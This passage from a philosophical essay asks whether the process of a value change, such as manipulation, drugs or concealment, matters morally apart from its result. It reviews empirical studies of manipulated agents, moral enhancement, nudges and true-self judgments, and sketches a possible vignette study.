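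*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II* uses a mountain rescue to show the problem this causes. You are driving Alastair and Bryan to hospital, and they will die if you are late. On the way you see a boulder rolling towards Charlie, who is trapped. Saving him would make you late, so you drive on. In a second version, the boulder is blocking the road, and you can get through only by pushing it onto Charlie. Driving on seems permissible and pushing the boulder does not, although Charlie dies and the other two live either way. This pair suggests that the difference between killing and letting die matters, while the two drownings suggest that it doesn't. If both pairs are well made, something must be wrong with the inference. According to Kagan, the inference fails because a feature that normally matters can lose its significance due to other features of the situation.

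The prior wish to change may be a feature of this kind. Suppose Daniel has no idea that jazz is worthwhile and takes a cloakroom job at a jazz club because he needs the money. After a few months he loves the music. He never wished to, but his change seems as innocent as in the original story. Now suppose Elsa joins the cult because she has always wanted to love jazz. Her wish may make a large difference to readers' verdicts, since the cult is now doing something to her that she asked for.

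An invented example with numbers shows how far two features can interact. Suppose readers rate how strongly they object to a change of values on a scale from 0 to 100, and give these imaginary ratings:

| | No concealment | Concealment |
|---|---|---|
| No drug | 10 | 30 |
| Drug | 20 | 80 |

From a baseline rating of 10, the drug alone adds 10 points and concealment alone adds 20. Adding these effects predicts a rating of 40 for both together, half the 80 that readers gave. The drug alone doubles the rating and concealment alone triples it, so multiplying the effects predicts 60, which is still too low. The likely reason is that secretly drugging someone is a different kind of act from offering him a pill or keeping quiet about one's plans.

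A researcher who tested the drug and concealment only separately might decide that neither matters much and look for another explanation of the objection to Elsa's story. Even with all four ratings, the share of the objection due to the drug depends on which feature is added first. The drug adds 10 of the 70 points if it comes first, and 50 if it comes after concealment. Testing every combination of two features requires four stories. Testing all seven features in the earlier table would require 128, some of which nobody could write because pressure and deception need another agent. A writer therefore has to choose a few combinations that seem likely to matter.

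It is tempting to conclude that one can never add up the contributions of separate features. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, disagrees, using an example inspired by Kant. On this view, it is better for a virtuous person to be happy than unhappy, but better for a vicious person to be unhappy. So happiness can make things better or worse, depending on what else is true. This conflicts with a simple rule of addition, where v stands for value:

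v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(Y)

Brown points out that this rule is absurd anyway. "X and X" is just X, so v(X) would have to be twice itself, and everything would have a value of zero. The rule goes wrong because it counts whatever X and Y have in common twice. He proposes a different one:

v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(not-X or Y)

The last term covers the part of "X and Y" that doesn't overlap with X. This rule is compatible with Kant's view, so Brown suggests that Kagan should have called the mistake the *naive* additive fallacy.

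Brown's repair still doesn't make the contrast argument work. The new rule adds the value of using a drug to the value of "either there was no drug or there was concealment". The sum can be correct for all four stories, but only with components like this either-or condition, which nobody could put into a story alone. A contrast argument requires measuring a feature's effect in one story and applying the result to another, and the new rule doesn't allow this.

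Kagan's objection has only a limited effect on Ammann's conclusion. She needs only for the process to make a moral difference in at least one pair of cases, and a well-matched pair could be evidence of that. That pair would not show that a loss of self-determination is equally serious in every case. Likewise, if her opponents find a pair in which the process seems not to matter, they haven't shown that it never does.

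### Why people say a manipulated man is unfree

Readers can't reliably tell us which feature they were reacting to. Sripada (2011), in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, calls this the critical features problem, and he doubts that philosophers can solve it by reflecting on cases. People who read the same story imagine different things. Even when they imagine the same thing, they are unreliable about what caused their reaction, as the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in a 1977 review. Someone could sincerely say that she disapproves of the cult because of the drugs and be wrong about what caused her disapproval.

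Sripada studied the problem in connection with free will. Incompatibilists think nobody is free if earlier causes determine everything people do, while compatibilists think people could still be free. Most philosophers on both sides agree that a manipulated person seems unfree, but they disagree about why. Incompatibilists say she lacks ultimate control over the desires and values she acts on. Many compatibilists say manipulation impairs the abilities that make people free.

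Sripada describes two forms this impairment might take. One is corrupted information, in which the manipulator has kept the victim from learning things he needs to weigh his options properly. The other is deep self discordance, in which the victim acts on values that the manipulator has laid over his own. If the compatibilists are right, people should tend to call a manipulated man unfree if they think he is impaired in these ways, and free otherwise.

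Sripada recruited 240 people online for his first study. They all read about Bill, who sees Mrs. White, a woman he hates, jogging in the park. He thinks calmly and carefully about his values, decides to kill her, does so, and wholeheartedly endorses what he has done. They then read about Dr. Z, an expert at indoctrination who also hates Mrs. White. Dr. Z plans to take an infant from an orphanage and raise him to want her dead, rewarding the right behaviour and scripting the major events of his life. He has already tried the plan on five other children, each of whom grew up to kill the intended target.

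Half the participants read that Dr. Z had carried out this plan on Bill, who never found out. The other half read that another family had adopted Bill at the last minute, and that he had come to hate Mrs. White by chance. Everyone then rated nine statements on a seven-point scale. Three were about Bill's free will, control and moral responsibility, three about corrupted information, and three about his deep self.

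When Dr. Z had done nothing, 91 per cent agreed that Bill killed Mrs. White of his own free will, compared with only 36 per cent when Dr. Z had raised him. Reading about the manipulation also made people less willing to call Bill morally responsible, but on average they still leaned towards saying that he was.

Sripada found that participants who saw more corrupted information or more discordance in Bill tended to rate him as having less free will, with correlations between −0.44 and −0.65. He then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the story's effect on judgments of free will passed through judgments that Bill was impaired. He tested the six statements about impairment one at a time. For five, the indirect effect was statistically significant and made up between 17 and 45 per cent of the total effect.

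Finally, he fitted a structural equation model, which treats answers to related questions as signs of a single underlying judgment and estimates the links between all the judgments together. In this model, participants' judgments about corrupted information and deep self discordance accounted for 82 per cent of the story's effect on their judgments of Bill's free will. The remaining direct effect was not statistically significant, so once the first two judgments were known, knowing which story a participant had read added little to predicting her judgment of free will.

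But participants might have misunderstood the manipulation and imagined that Bill knew nothing about right and wrong. In a second study, Sripada gave 120 people the manipulation story with an extra paragraph explaining that Bill had learned about morality and different ways of living, knew the truth about Mrs. White, and wasn't acting on an irresistible impulse. He had hopes and dreams like anyone else, but his core values permitted killing her.

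This time, 66 per cent agreed that he killed her of his own free will. Average agreement with the statements about corrupted information fell from 63 to 30 per cent. The three deep self ratings changed much less, only one of them significantly. When Sripada compared this group with the people in the first study who had read that Dr. Z did nothing, the three deep self statements together accounted for 90 per cent of the remaining gap in judgments of free will. The extra paragraph seems to have removed most of the worry about what Bill knew, but many participants still suspected that the real Bill didn't want to kill anyone.

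### What mediation analysis leaves open

Sripada concludes that people respond to impairment and not to a lack of ultimate control. His data fit this conclusion but don't establish it. He assigned the stories at random, so the difference between the stories caused the difference in the ratings, but he didn't assign participants' beliefs about Bill's deep self. Participants might have decided for some other reason that Bill was unfree, and then inferred that the killing didn't reflect who he truly was. Or they might have felt sorry for him, which could have influenced both answers. A mediation analysis can give the same result under either of these explanations as under Sripada's.

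Sripada argues that if people cared about ultimate control, which he didn't measure, its influence should have shown up in the direct path from the story to judgments of free will, and he found no significant direct effect. But this argument works only if ultimate control influences people separately from the things he did measure. Suppose a participant notices that Bill had no control over the source of his values, infers that these aren't really Bill's values, and so judges him unfree. This influence would count in the analysis as an effect of deep self discordance, even though the lack of ultimate control started it.

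Two of the three deep self statements also describe the manipulation. One is that Bill killed only because Dr. Z wanted him to, and the other is that Dr. Z constrained him to act against what he wanted deep down. Someone who read that Dr. Z never got near Bill would have little reason to agree with either, so the answers partly reflect which story a person read. This may exaggerate how much of the effect the two statements explain. In the first study, they accounted for 45 and 33 per cent of it, while the third statement, which doesn't mention Dr. Z, accounted for 17 per cent.

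Measurement error can also make a cause look weaker than it is. In *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start*, Cova answers Björnsson's objection that judgments about the deep self explain only part of the effect of manipulation. Cova simulated data in which beliefs about the deep self were the only cause of responsibility judgments. When he added some measurement error, the analysis no longer attributed the whole effect to those beliefs. Because participants answer metaphorical questions about who someone is "deep down" rather imprecisely, he thinks it is unreasonable to demand that their answers explain the whole effect.

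The extra paragraph in the second study is better evidence about causes, because Sripada changed the description of Bill and the verdicts changed too. It isn't conclusive, since the paragraph altered several things at once and he compared people from two separate studies. His original pair also combines several features of Elsa's story, since Dr. Z has a purpose, uses concealment, and controls Bill's whole childhood. The purpose may matter by itself. Cova reports that when Feltz controlled for the manipulator's intention in a 2013 study of similar cases, participants tended to hold the manipulated people responsible.

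### Whether readers think Elsa is impaired

These results should be applied to Elsa with some caution, because Bill was an infant when Dr. Z took him and had no earlier values to lose, and because participants judged his freedom, not whether Dr. Z had formed his values acceptably. Still, the studies raise a possibility that the argument from Daniel and Elsa overlooks. Readers may think the two still differ at the end, although both love jazz. They may think that Daniel can think clearly about jazz and Elsa can't, or that the real Elsa still finds it boring. If that is why they disapprove, they are judging Elsa's present condition, not how she came to love jazz. They have also misunderstood the case, because Ammann needs Elsa's love of jazz to be as real as Daniel's.

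But if drugs and exhaustion kept Elsa from thinking clearly while her values were changing, Ammann could cite that impairment as a fact about the process. Sripada's statements mostly concern Bill's state when he killed Mrs. White. A study of Elsa would need separate questions about whether she could think clearly while she was in the cult and whether she can think clearly now.

One could also give Elsa an extra paragraph like Bill's, saying that she left the cult two years ago and takes no drugs. She knows exactly what its members did to her. She has friends who can't stand jazz, and she understands what they dislike about it, but she still goes to a concert most weeks and can say what she hears in the music. If readers object to the change as strongly as before, it would be hard to explain their objection by a belief that she is still impaired. If most of them stop objecting, the original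 verdict probably depended less on the process than Ammann supposes. Daniel would need a similar paragraph, without the cult, so that the two stories don't differ in another way.

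## Asking people whether the process matters

Much of the argument so far has relied on guesses about what readers would say. Researchers have tested some of these guesses by asking people, but most asked about freedom, responsibility or public policy rather than whether a change of values was acceptable. Applying their results to value change therefore requires some interpretation.

### How a contrastive vignette study works

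A contrastive vignette study can test Ammann's prediction. Each participant reads one version of a story, chosen at random, without knowing that there are others, and everyone answers the same questions. Because the versions are assigned at random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be due to chance must come from the difference between the stories. If participants instead read the stories of Daniel and Elsa together and were asked whether the process matters, they could guess what the researcher was looking for, and many might give that answer to be helpful.

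Fitz, Nadler and colleagues (2013), in *Public Attitudes Toward Cognitive Enhancement*, used the method to study technologies that improve normal mental functioning. In one experiment, 252 people read about a 42-year-old magazine editor who takes a pill to improve her attention and occasionally sleeps badly because of it. Her abilities are normal in one version, while in the other they have declined slightly but are still within the normal range for her age. People who read about the decline thought the pill was more worth the risk. The stories are otherwise the same, so this difference is hard to explain any other way.

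Fitz and colleagues treat the difference between the groups' average ratings as the main result and put little weight on the ratings themselves, because they think people's stated opinions are unreliable. This is sensible for testing whether a detail of a story affects people's judgments. But Ammann's premise is about what most people would say, so testing it requires their stated opinions too.

### Acceptable, free, responsible, legitimate

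Even with a well-matched pair, researchers have to decide what to ask, and similar-sounding questions can get different answers.

Suppose Daniel books a six-week jazz cruise instead of going to concerts near home. The ship calls at no ports, and the band is audible in every cabin. By the second day he wants to get off, but by the fifth week he loves the music. He knew all this when he booked, and afterwards he is delighted that he went. Most people would presumably call his change of values acceptable. But he could not slow, stop or redirect it once the ship had sailed, which counts against its legitimacy on Ammann's criterion. Asking whether a change is "acceptable" asks for an overall verdict, so people may take into account that Daniel chose the cruise and was glad he did. A change can also be legitimate by her criterion but unacceptable, as Chuck's was when he made himself a killer.

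"Responsible" is further from what Ammann needs, because it usually concerns what someone does after her values have changed. Talbert thinks Beth can be the victim of the dean's manipulation and still be to blame for injuring Ann. The word is also ambiguous. Cova gave some participants a version of the story in which Bill saves Mrs. White instead of killing her, and asked whether he was morally responsible for saving her. Many thought this meant whether he had a duty to save her. In his next study, Cova asked whether it would be fair to hold Bill responsible.

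Judgments about freedom don't match judgments about responsibility either. Cova gave new participants the story in which Dr. Z raises Bill to kill, but Bill grows up with a normal understanding of morality. Seventy-five per cent agreed that Bill was morally responsible for the killing, but only 65 per cent agreed that he did it of his own free will. The same people answered both questions about the same story, so the difference comes from the question.

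"Was there anything wrong with the way Elsa came to love jazz?" would be a plainer question than whether the change was legitimate. In ordinary English, "legitimate" often means "lawful", so some people would start wondering whether Elsa's drugs were legal.

### A pill or a video game

One study comes fairly close to varying the process while keeping the result the same. Specker, Schermer and Reiner (2017), in *Public Attitudes Towards Moral Enhancement. Evidence that Means Matter Morally*, asked Americans to imagine a 13-year-old who bullies another child at school and is offered a programme to increase empathy. Every day for four weeks, the bully either takes a pill or plays a video game, depending on the version. The researchers described the two programmes as equally safe and effective, and tried to make the pill sound harmless by saying it was based on oxytocin, a natural hormone. Some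 participants imagined the bully as their own child, and others imagined their child as the victim.

Of the 384 people who completed the survey, 91 were excluded because they could not correctly say which child was theirs, leaving 293. They rated how good an idea it would be for the bully to take part, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 42 points higher for the video game than for the pill (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 49). This gap was 1.38 times the typical spread of ratings within a group (standardised difference *d* = 1.38). Psychologists usually call a *d* above 0.8 large.

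The participants then answered a series of more demanding questions, and the game came out ahead every time.

| Question | Advantage of the game, in points | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a good idea for the bully to take part? | 42 | 1.38 |
| Should the bully have to take part? | 45 | 1.39 |
| Should children have to take part if a test shows they may become bullies? | 27 | 0.84 |
| Should all children have to take part? | 43 | 1.33 |
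| Would society be better off if everyone had to? | 31 | 0.82 |
| Would you take part yourself? | 39 | 1.13 |

Whose child the bully was mattered much less. The effect was clearest for the compulsory pill, which people rated about 13 points higher for somebody else's child than for their own.

These results are strong evidence that the means matter to people, but it is less clear that self-determination explains why. The gap was about the same whether children volunteered, and so could decline either programme, or were required to take part and could decline neither. Ammann could reply that children have more control over a game's effects even when both programmes are compulsory, because they can ignore the game's lessons but can't stop a pill from working once they have swallowed it. But it is not obvious that participants had this in mind.

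It is also unclear whether either programme changes the bully's values. A child can get better at understanding what other people feel without caring about them more, and some bullies already understand this well.

### What the participants wrote

Specker and colleagues asked participants to explain their answers, and a coder sorted the comments by theme without knowing which story each person had read. The most common objection was that drugs shouldn't be used for this (68 times), followed by complaints that the programme was superficial and treated only the symptoms (36), doubts that it would work (32), the view that other approaches should come first (31), and worries about safety (16). Participants raised each of these objections, except the doubts about effectiveness, significantly more often in response to the pill.

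People who liked the video game often cited its safety, and people who disliked the pill worried about side effects and addiction, even though both programmes were described as equally safe in the story. They evidently didn't believe this, so some of the 42 points may reflect a judgment about risk. We can't tell how much from the comments, especially since people are often wrong about what caused their own verdicts.

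The complaint about superficiality is more helpful to Ammann. Specker and colleagues suggest that people want the bully to learn and understand why bullying is wrong. When participants described the right response to bullying, they mentioned teaching 48 times and punishment only 8 times. This may reflect a preference for one process over another, but it may also reflect a preference for a different result, because a child who has learned why bullying is wrong ends up in a different state from a child who just feels more sympathy. If participants imagined that only the game would teach the child anything, they weren't comparing two routes to the same result. The child's moral agency, which is the theme closest to self-determination, came up only twice in their accounts of the right response.

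The means also affected support in a later online survey in Serbia about a similar bullying case. This time, each of the 337 respondents rated both drug-based and drug-free methods. They were volunteers, 70 per cent were women, and more than a third had advanced degrees, so they don't represent Serbia as a whole. A statistical analysis of which answers tended to go together identified one group of attitudes that the researchers called "fear of change". Its most typical item was the statement that moral enhancement by biomedical means is unethical because the means are unethical. That statement is close to a general principle about process, but it leaves out what is wrong with the means.

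### The parity principle

Some philosophers would say that participants had no good reason to prefer the game. Neil Levy defends the parity principle, which holds that changing someone by intervening in the brain is not in itself worse than changing them through their surroundings. If a pill is dangerous or is forced on a child, the objection is to the danger or the force, and it applies equally to a dangerous or forced course of lessons. Specker and colleagues quote a similar argument from David DeGrazia. People worry that whoever designs a moral pill might instil the wrong values, but parents and schoolteachers could do that too.

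In *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, Pugh (2017) discusses two examples from the philosopher Thomas Douglas. A man who is repeatedly unfaithful avoids situations that tend to arouse him. Another man thinks he should care more about the global poor but can't muster much sympathy, so he sets up his television to influence his feelings. Neither man reasons his way to better emotions, but neither seems to do anything wrong. If so, a method isn't objectionable merely because it works directly on the emotions.

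But both men chose to do this to themselves. If the second man's wife had secretly set up the television, his new sympathy for the poor would look more suspicious, even though no drug was involved. This supports the parity principle, because it suggests that secrecy can make a change objectionable whether or not the change acts directly on the brain.

Critics of parity reply that ordinary moral education has features that biomedical methods lack. Specker and colleagues mention Robert Sparrow's view that a teacher and a pupil meet as moral equals, whereas someone who reshapes another person's character with a drug does not treat him as an equal. Others argue that the usual methods let the person take an active part and respond to reasons, while a drug bypasses his reasoning. These are serious objections to many uses of drugs, but they don't show that drugs are worse in themselves, because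 a drug could lack the bad feature and a lesson could have it, as when a child is drilled to repeat slogans with little reasoning of her own.

A drug could also support learning instead of replacing it. *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement* quotes a proposal by Brian Earp and colleagues that drugs should have "a *facilitating*, rather than *determining* role" in moral learning. Researchers could use this idea to test why people dislike the pill. Suppose the bully takes a pill that only makes it easier to concentrate, and then spends four weeks discussing what bullying does to its victims. If people rate this as highly as the same discussions without a pill, they probably objected to the original pill because it changed the bully without any learning. If they still dislike it, they may dislike giving pills to children.

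In a related comparison, Fitz and colleagues found no significant difference between people's willingness to accept the risks of an attention pill and of a device that stimulates the brain with electricity. But the person in their story was an adult who chose the treatment, and both methods act on the brain, so this tells us little about whether people would prefer a video game.

The parity principle creates a difficulty for anyone who uses the survey to support Ammann's argument, though a survey can't settle whether the principle is true. The argument assumes that widely shared verdicts are good evidence of what is right. If they are, the strong preference for the game is also some evidence that pills are worse than games, even when the two are equally safe. Ammann's criterion doesn't imply this, and many people who accept her distinction would reject it. They could say that a general mistrust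 of pills influenced participants, but then they need a reason to think that a general mistrust of cults doesn't explain the verdict on Elsa. Philosophers have not reached agreement either. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* (Specker, Focquaert and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 85 articles and found enough arguments for and against the moral importance of means and processes to give these a category of their own.

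### Most people excuse Sally

In *Are the folk historicists about moral responsibility?*, Taylor and Maranges (2020) had one group read Mele's story about Sally, a kind woman whom psychologists turn into a killer overnight. Another group read about a Sally who became cruel without manipulation. The two women are meant to have nearly the same psychology by the time they kill.

In the group that read about the manipulation, 58 per cent denied that Sally was morally responsible and 9.3 per cent were undecided. In the other group, 2.9 per cent denied it and 1 per cent were undecided. So about 33 per cent of the first group held Sally responsible, compared with 96 per cent of the second. In the first group, 54 per cent also denied that she deserved punishment, compared with 4 per cent in the second.

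Taylor and Maranges ran three experiments and concluded that ordinary people's idea of responsibility is at least partly historical. They compare it to sunburn. A heat lamp can damage skin exactly as the sun does, but the result isn't sunburn, because the sun didn't cause it. They also found that people held the manipulated Sally less responsible because they thought she had less free will, not because they thought she had become a different person.

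The two stories also differ in what Sally was like before. The manipulated Sally had worked to make herself a good person, while the other had become a bad one. Taylor and Maranges acknowledge this and cite earlier research in which people's past efforts and character affected how much others blamed them. They say they couldn't avoid the difference because they wanted to test Mele's example, in which psychologists suddenly reverse a good person's values. But participants may have excused the manipulated Sally partly because she used to be kind.

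Making both women kind at the start would partly solve this. One would later decide to make herself cruel and work at it for years, while psychologists would change the other overnight. Then nobody could excuse only one of them on the grounds that she was once good. But it would be hard to explain why a kind woman would want to become cruel.

Taylor and Maranges say their findings challenge earlier research suggesting that people don't consider a person's history when judging responsibility. Researchers disagree less about whether manipulation has any effect. Murray and Lombrozo replicated the finding that manipulation lowers judgments of responsibility, and ran six further experiments to find out which of its features cause this. It is harder to determine whether these judgments fall far enough that most people no longer hold the manipulated person responsible.

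Cova's results for Bill suggest that the process often doesn't matter to people, since 75 per cent of participants still held him responsible. One possible reason for the difference is that Sally, unlike Bill, had earlier values to lose. If that is the reason, it supports Ammann, because only Sally's case is a change of values in the ordinary sense. But other details could also explain the difference, since Bill's story includes a paragraph emphasising how normal he is, and Sally kills only a few hours after being manipulated. Researchers would have to vary these details within a single study to find out what makes the difference.

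### Averages and majorities

Suppose people rate, on a scale from 0 to 100, how acceptable a change of values is. The average is 80 for one story and 60 for another in which only the process is different. A 20-point drop in the average can come about in several ways, so it doesn't by itself show that most people think the process matters. To keep the arithmetic simple, imagine that everyone would give the first story exactly 80.

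| Ratings of the second story | Average | People who rate it below 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives it 60 | 60 | None |
| A quarter give it 0, and the rest still give it 80 | 60 | A quarter |
| Half give it 20, and half give it 100 | 60 | Half |

In the first row, everyone thinks the process makes some difference, but nobody thinks the second change is unacceptable. In the second row, a quarter of people shift their ratings by 80 points, and the process makes no difference to the rest. In the third row, half the people think the second process is better. The averages alone don't distinguish these situations.

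A difference between averages does set a minimum for how many people rate one story lower than the other. One person's two ratings can differ by at most 100 points on this scale, so a 20-point fall means that at least 20 per cent of people rate the second story lower. The 42-point gap in the study by Specker and colleagues implies that at least 42 per cent of people would rate the game above the pill, if we ignore sampling error. Only a gap of more than 50 points would guarantee a majority.

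The true figure is probably much higher than 42 per cent. If the ratings of the game and the pill both followed a bell curve with the same spread, a *d* of 1.38 would mean a randomly chosen rating of the game had about an 84 per cent chance of being higher than a randomly chosen rating of the pill. But these ratings come from different people, and ratings on a scale with fixed ends often don't follow a bell curve. Someone could also rate the game higher and still think both are good ideas, for example by giving the game 95 and the pill 70.

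After the main questions, Specker and colleagues had participants read about the programme they had not yet seen. The researchers reminded them how they had rated compulsory use of the first programme, then asked them to rate compulsory use of the second. Comparing each person's two ratings would show how many people preferred the game, and how many approved of the game but not the pill, but the article doesn't report these numbers.

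Studies that report percentages are more informative. Fitz and colleagues asked 161 people whether the magazine editor's pill gave her a chance to gain something or to avoid a loss. It was a gain according to 84 per cent of people when her abilities were normal, and 69 per cent when they had slipped slightly. The difference was statistically significant, but most people in both groups called it a gain.

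In Cova's study, average agreement that Bill was responsible for the killing fell from 2.68 without manipulation to 1.03 with it, on a scale from −3 to 3. That drop is more than a quarter of the scale's length, but the share of people who agreed at all fell only from 98 to 75 per cent. So at least 23 per cent of people would hold Bill responsible without manipulation but not with it, and at most 25 per cent would, because only 25 per cent didn't hold the manipulated Bill responsible. For about three quarters of people, the manipulation wouldn't change whether they held him responsible.

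For Sally, by contrast, the share who held her responsible fell from 96 to 33 per cent, so at least 63 per cent of people would give the two Sallys different verdicts. Sripada's first study also implies a majority, since the share who thought Bill killed of his own free will was 55 percentage points lower when Dr. Z had raised him. These results are the best evidence so far that most people's verdicts can depend on someone's history. But the verdicts are about free will and responsibility for a killing, and the stories differ in more than the process.

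### Nudges and hidden influence

Some researchers have studied milder kinds of influence than Dr. Z's. A nudge is a way of presenting a choice that makes people more likely to pick one option without ruling out the others, such as putting the fruit in front of the cakes. Felsen, Castelo and Reiner (2013), in *Decisional enhancement and autonomy*, compared overt nudges, which engage conscious thinking, with covert nudges, which work on subconscious processes. They expected people to find the overt nudges more acceptable. *American attitudes toward nudges* reports that the overt nudges did have greater appeal.

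This makes it more plausible that readers care whether an influence bypasses conscious thought, even without drugs or cults. But a nudge usually changes what someone chooses, not what she cares about. A person who takes the fruit because it is closer may like cake as much as ever. Also, "covert" here means that a nudge works subconsciously, which it can do even if a large sign explains it. So we can't infer from the study how people would judge the friend who secretly plans to make Daniel love jazz.

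Arad and Rubinstein (2018), in *The People's Perspective on Libertarian-Paternalistic Policies*, ran online experiments on similar government policies. Most participants accepted the policies, but a substantial proportion opposed them and wanted the government just to provide information, even though this would be less effective. A minority even refused the option the government was promoting, although they would have chosen it otherwise. They apparently disliked the government's method enough to give up a result they wanted.

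### Asking whether a change made someone wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) asked ordinary people directly about changes in values. They wanted to learn which values a chatbot should follow when it answers difficult questions, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. They define values as criteria that people use to make choices and that matter to them for more than instrumental reasons, which is close to caring about something for its own sake.

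The researchers recruited 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. A chatbot interviewed them about what they pay attention to when they make choices, and summarised each person's value on a card. GPT-4, a language model, then wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one of these values to another. Each participant read three stories and answered "yes", "no" or "not sure" when asked whether the person in each had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers linked the two values, recording the second as wiser than the first in that situation. The final set had 85 values and 100 of these links. For example, participants thought it was wiser to help someone put her own understanding into words than to give her a list of different viewpoints.

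So people are willing to say that a change of values was an improvement, and they often agree with each other. But "wiser" is partly a judgment about the new value, and nobody read a second version in which the same person reached the same value through pressure or deception. The researchers also instructed GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they admit that the model's biases could affect the results. Each majority also consisted of only a few people. If 500 people read three stories each, they made 1,500 judgments, an average of at most 15 for each of the 100 links.

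### What a direct study would look like

Ammann's argument raises the question of whether two people can come to the same new value, one in an acceptable way and the other not. No one seems to have published a study that puts this question to people, though it would not be difficult to run one. Participants could compare Matt and Rob, the two former climbers, or two versions of the story of Daniel and his friend, one in which the friend's plan is open and one in which it is secret.

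Each participant would first read one story, chosen at random, and answer a question such as "Was there anything wrong with the way Matt's priorities changed?" Other questions would ask whether his new priorities are good or bad, whether he is worse off, and whether he can think clearly about them now. These would help show whether people were objecting to something other than the process. Everyone would then read the other story and answer the same questions.

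The first set of answers would compare people who didn't know what the study was about. Participants could guess its purpose by the time they gave the second set, which might affect their answers. But the second set would show how many people object to one change and not to the other, which is needed to support a claim about most people. With 400 participants, the margin of error on a percentage near 50 is about five points, so 60 per cent giving split verdicts would be convincing evidence of a majority, while 52 per cent would not.

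Finally, the researchers could ask about the general principle. They might describe the violent bigot who is tricked into kindness and ask whether something can be wrong with how a person's values changed even when the new values are better. That question should come last, because people who have just agreed with a principle may feel obliged to judge the next story by it.

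## Checking whether people are judging the result instead

When a man joins a church, friends who share his new faith may say that he has found himself, while friends who think it is nonsense may suspect that someone manipulated him. Both groups can judge without knowing how he converted. If people generally judge this way, calling a value change "legitimate" may mean little more than that they like the new values. That would be a serious problem for Ammann, who holds that whether a process is acceptable doesn't depend on the value it produces.

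The nearest research concerns the true self, which is what people take to be the deepest and most authentic part of a person.

### Changes for the better

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people are more likely to see someone's true self in behaviour they consider morally good than in behaviour they consider bad. They attribute this to a belief that everyone is, deep down, drawn to be good. Someone who believes this will tend to think that a drunk who sobers up has revealed his true self, and that a sober man who becomes a drunk has moved away from his.

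The first two of these studies had only 130 and 201 participants. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both with 803 Americans. In the first study, each participant read twelve short stories about someone whose behavior or thinking had changed. For one story, half the sample read about a deadbeat parent who reformed, and the other half read about a parent who changed for the worse. Everyone read about four good changes, four bad ones and four neutral ones, such as a switch between PCs and Macs or between cats and dogs.

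Participants then said what had caused each change. They could choose the person's true self, the "surface self" (which the researchers described as things the person had learned from society or others), or neither. On average, they chose the true self for 68 per cent of the good changes, 54 per cent of the bad ones and 37 per cent of the neutral ones. They also rated, on a nine-point scale, how true the changed person was being to the deepest part of themselves. The averages were 6.8 for good changes, 5.2 for bad and 5.7 for neutral.

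Lee and Feldman report the size of the effect as partial eta squared:

partial η² = variation due to the kind of change / (variation due to the kind of change + unexplained variation)

The calculation leaves out overall differences between participants, such as some giving high ratings to everything. A value of 0.2 means that about a fifth of the remaining variation is associated with whether the change was good, bad or neutral. Lee and Feldman found 0.20 for the choice of cause and 0.22 for the scale. These are smaller than the 0.39 and 0.33 that Newman and colleagues had found, but psychologists usually call anything above 0.14 large. Part of the 0.20 for the choice of cause comes from the low figure for neutral changes, so it doesn't measure only the gap between good and bad changes.

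Not every story fitted the pattern. When a boss changed for the worse, 233 of 395 participants attributed the change to the boss's true self, but only 180 of 408 did so when the boss changed for the better. On the nine-point scale, though, the improved boss scored slightly higher than the worsened one.

Lee and Feldman also asked participants to rate how good and how bad people's true selves are, each from 0 to 100. Participants rated the average person's true self 72 for goodness and 27 for badness, and their own 83 and 15. *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self* reports that the belief that the true self is good also appears in groups with other cultural orientations.

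The stories give almost no information about how anyone changed. Some participants complained that they couldn't judge without knowing the person's motives, but most answered a question about what had caused the change, and the value of the result affected their answers. This is good evidence that people guess at a process from its result when they have no other information. It is weaker evidence about how people judge Daniel and Elsa, because Ammann tells her readers how the two changed, by describing the concerts and the cult.

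### The reader's own politics

People may agree that neglecting one's children is bad and still disagree about patriotism or religion. In the second study that Lee and Feldman repeated, all participants read the same eight stories. In four of them someone moves towards conservative values, for example from being unpatriotic to being patriotic. In the other four someone moves towards liberal values, for example from denying global warming to supporting the environment. Participants rated how far they agreed that something deep within the person had always been calling them to the new way of life. These are the average ratings, on a nine-point scale:

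| | 414 liberals | 218 conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Changes towards liberal values | 6.11 | 5.57 |
| Changes towards conservative values | 4.89 | 6.63 |

Both groups saw more of the true self in changes towards their own side. They read identical stories, so the difference between their judgments must come from the readers.

The partial eta squared for this effect of politics was 0.35, compared with 0.04 in the original study. A deepening political divide in America may explain some of the increase, but so may changes in the method. Newman and colleagues made everyone choose between "liberal" and "conservative". Lee and Feldman added "independent" and "other", which 171 people chose, so the two remaining groups were probably more partisan. They also replaced a slider with the nine-point scale. The original study was small enough that its estimate was imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence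 interval from 0 to 0.11. But the new interval runs from 0.29 to 0.41, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

Politics mattered mostly for the conservative changes. People who called themselves extremely liberal gave these an average of 4.34, while those who called themselves extremely conservative gave them 7.03. The same two groups were less than a point apart on the liberal changes. However, some of the "liberal" changes have little to do with party. Most conservatives presumably approve of the one in which a greedy person becomes generous and the one in which someone stops vandalising abortion clinics.

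Disapproval of the result may not be the only reason for a low rating. One of the conservative changes is from homosexuality to heterosexuality. A liberal reader might suspect that the person's family or church had applied pressure, and she would then be objecting to a process she had imagined. This is another reason for any study of legitimacy to describe the process fully.

Lee and Feldman also asked how well each change fitted social norms. Participants were slightly more likely to see the true self in a change if they thought it fitted those norms well, although one might expect people to see it in someone who defies convention. The correlations were mostly between 0.07 and 0.21 in the first set of stories and between 0.10 and 0.30 in the political ones. Even a correlation of 0.30 means that one set of ratings accounts for only 9 per cent of the variation in the other. Lee and Feldman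 didn't vary the norms, so the correlations don't show whether norms influence ideas about the true self. Moral approval could influence both ratings, because in the first set of stories participants tended to think a change was morally better when it fitted the norms, with most correlations between 0.40 and 0.70.

### The same accident in both directions

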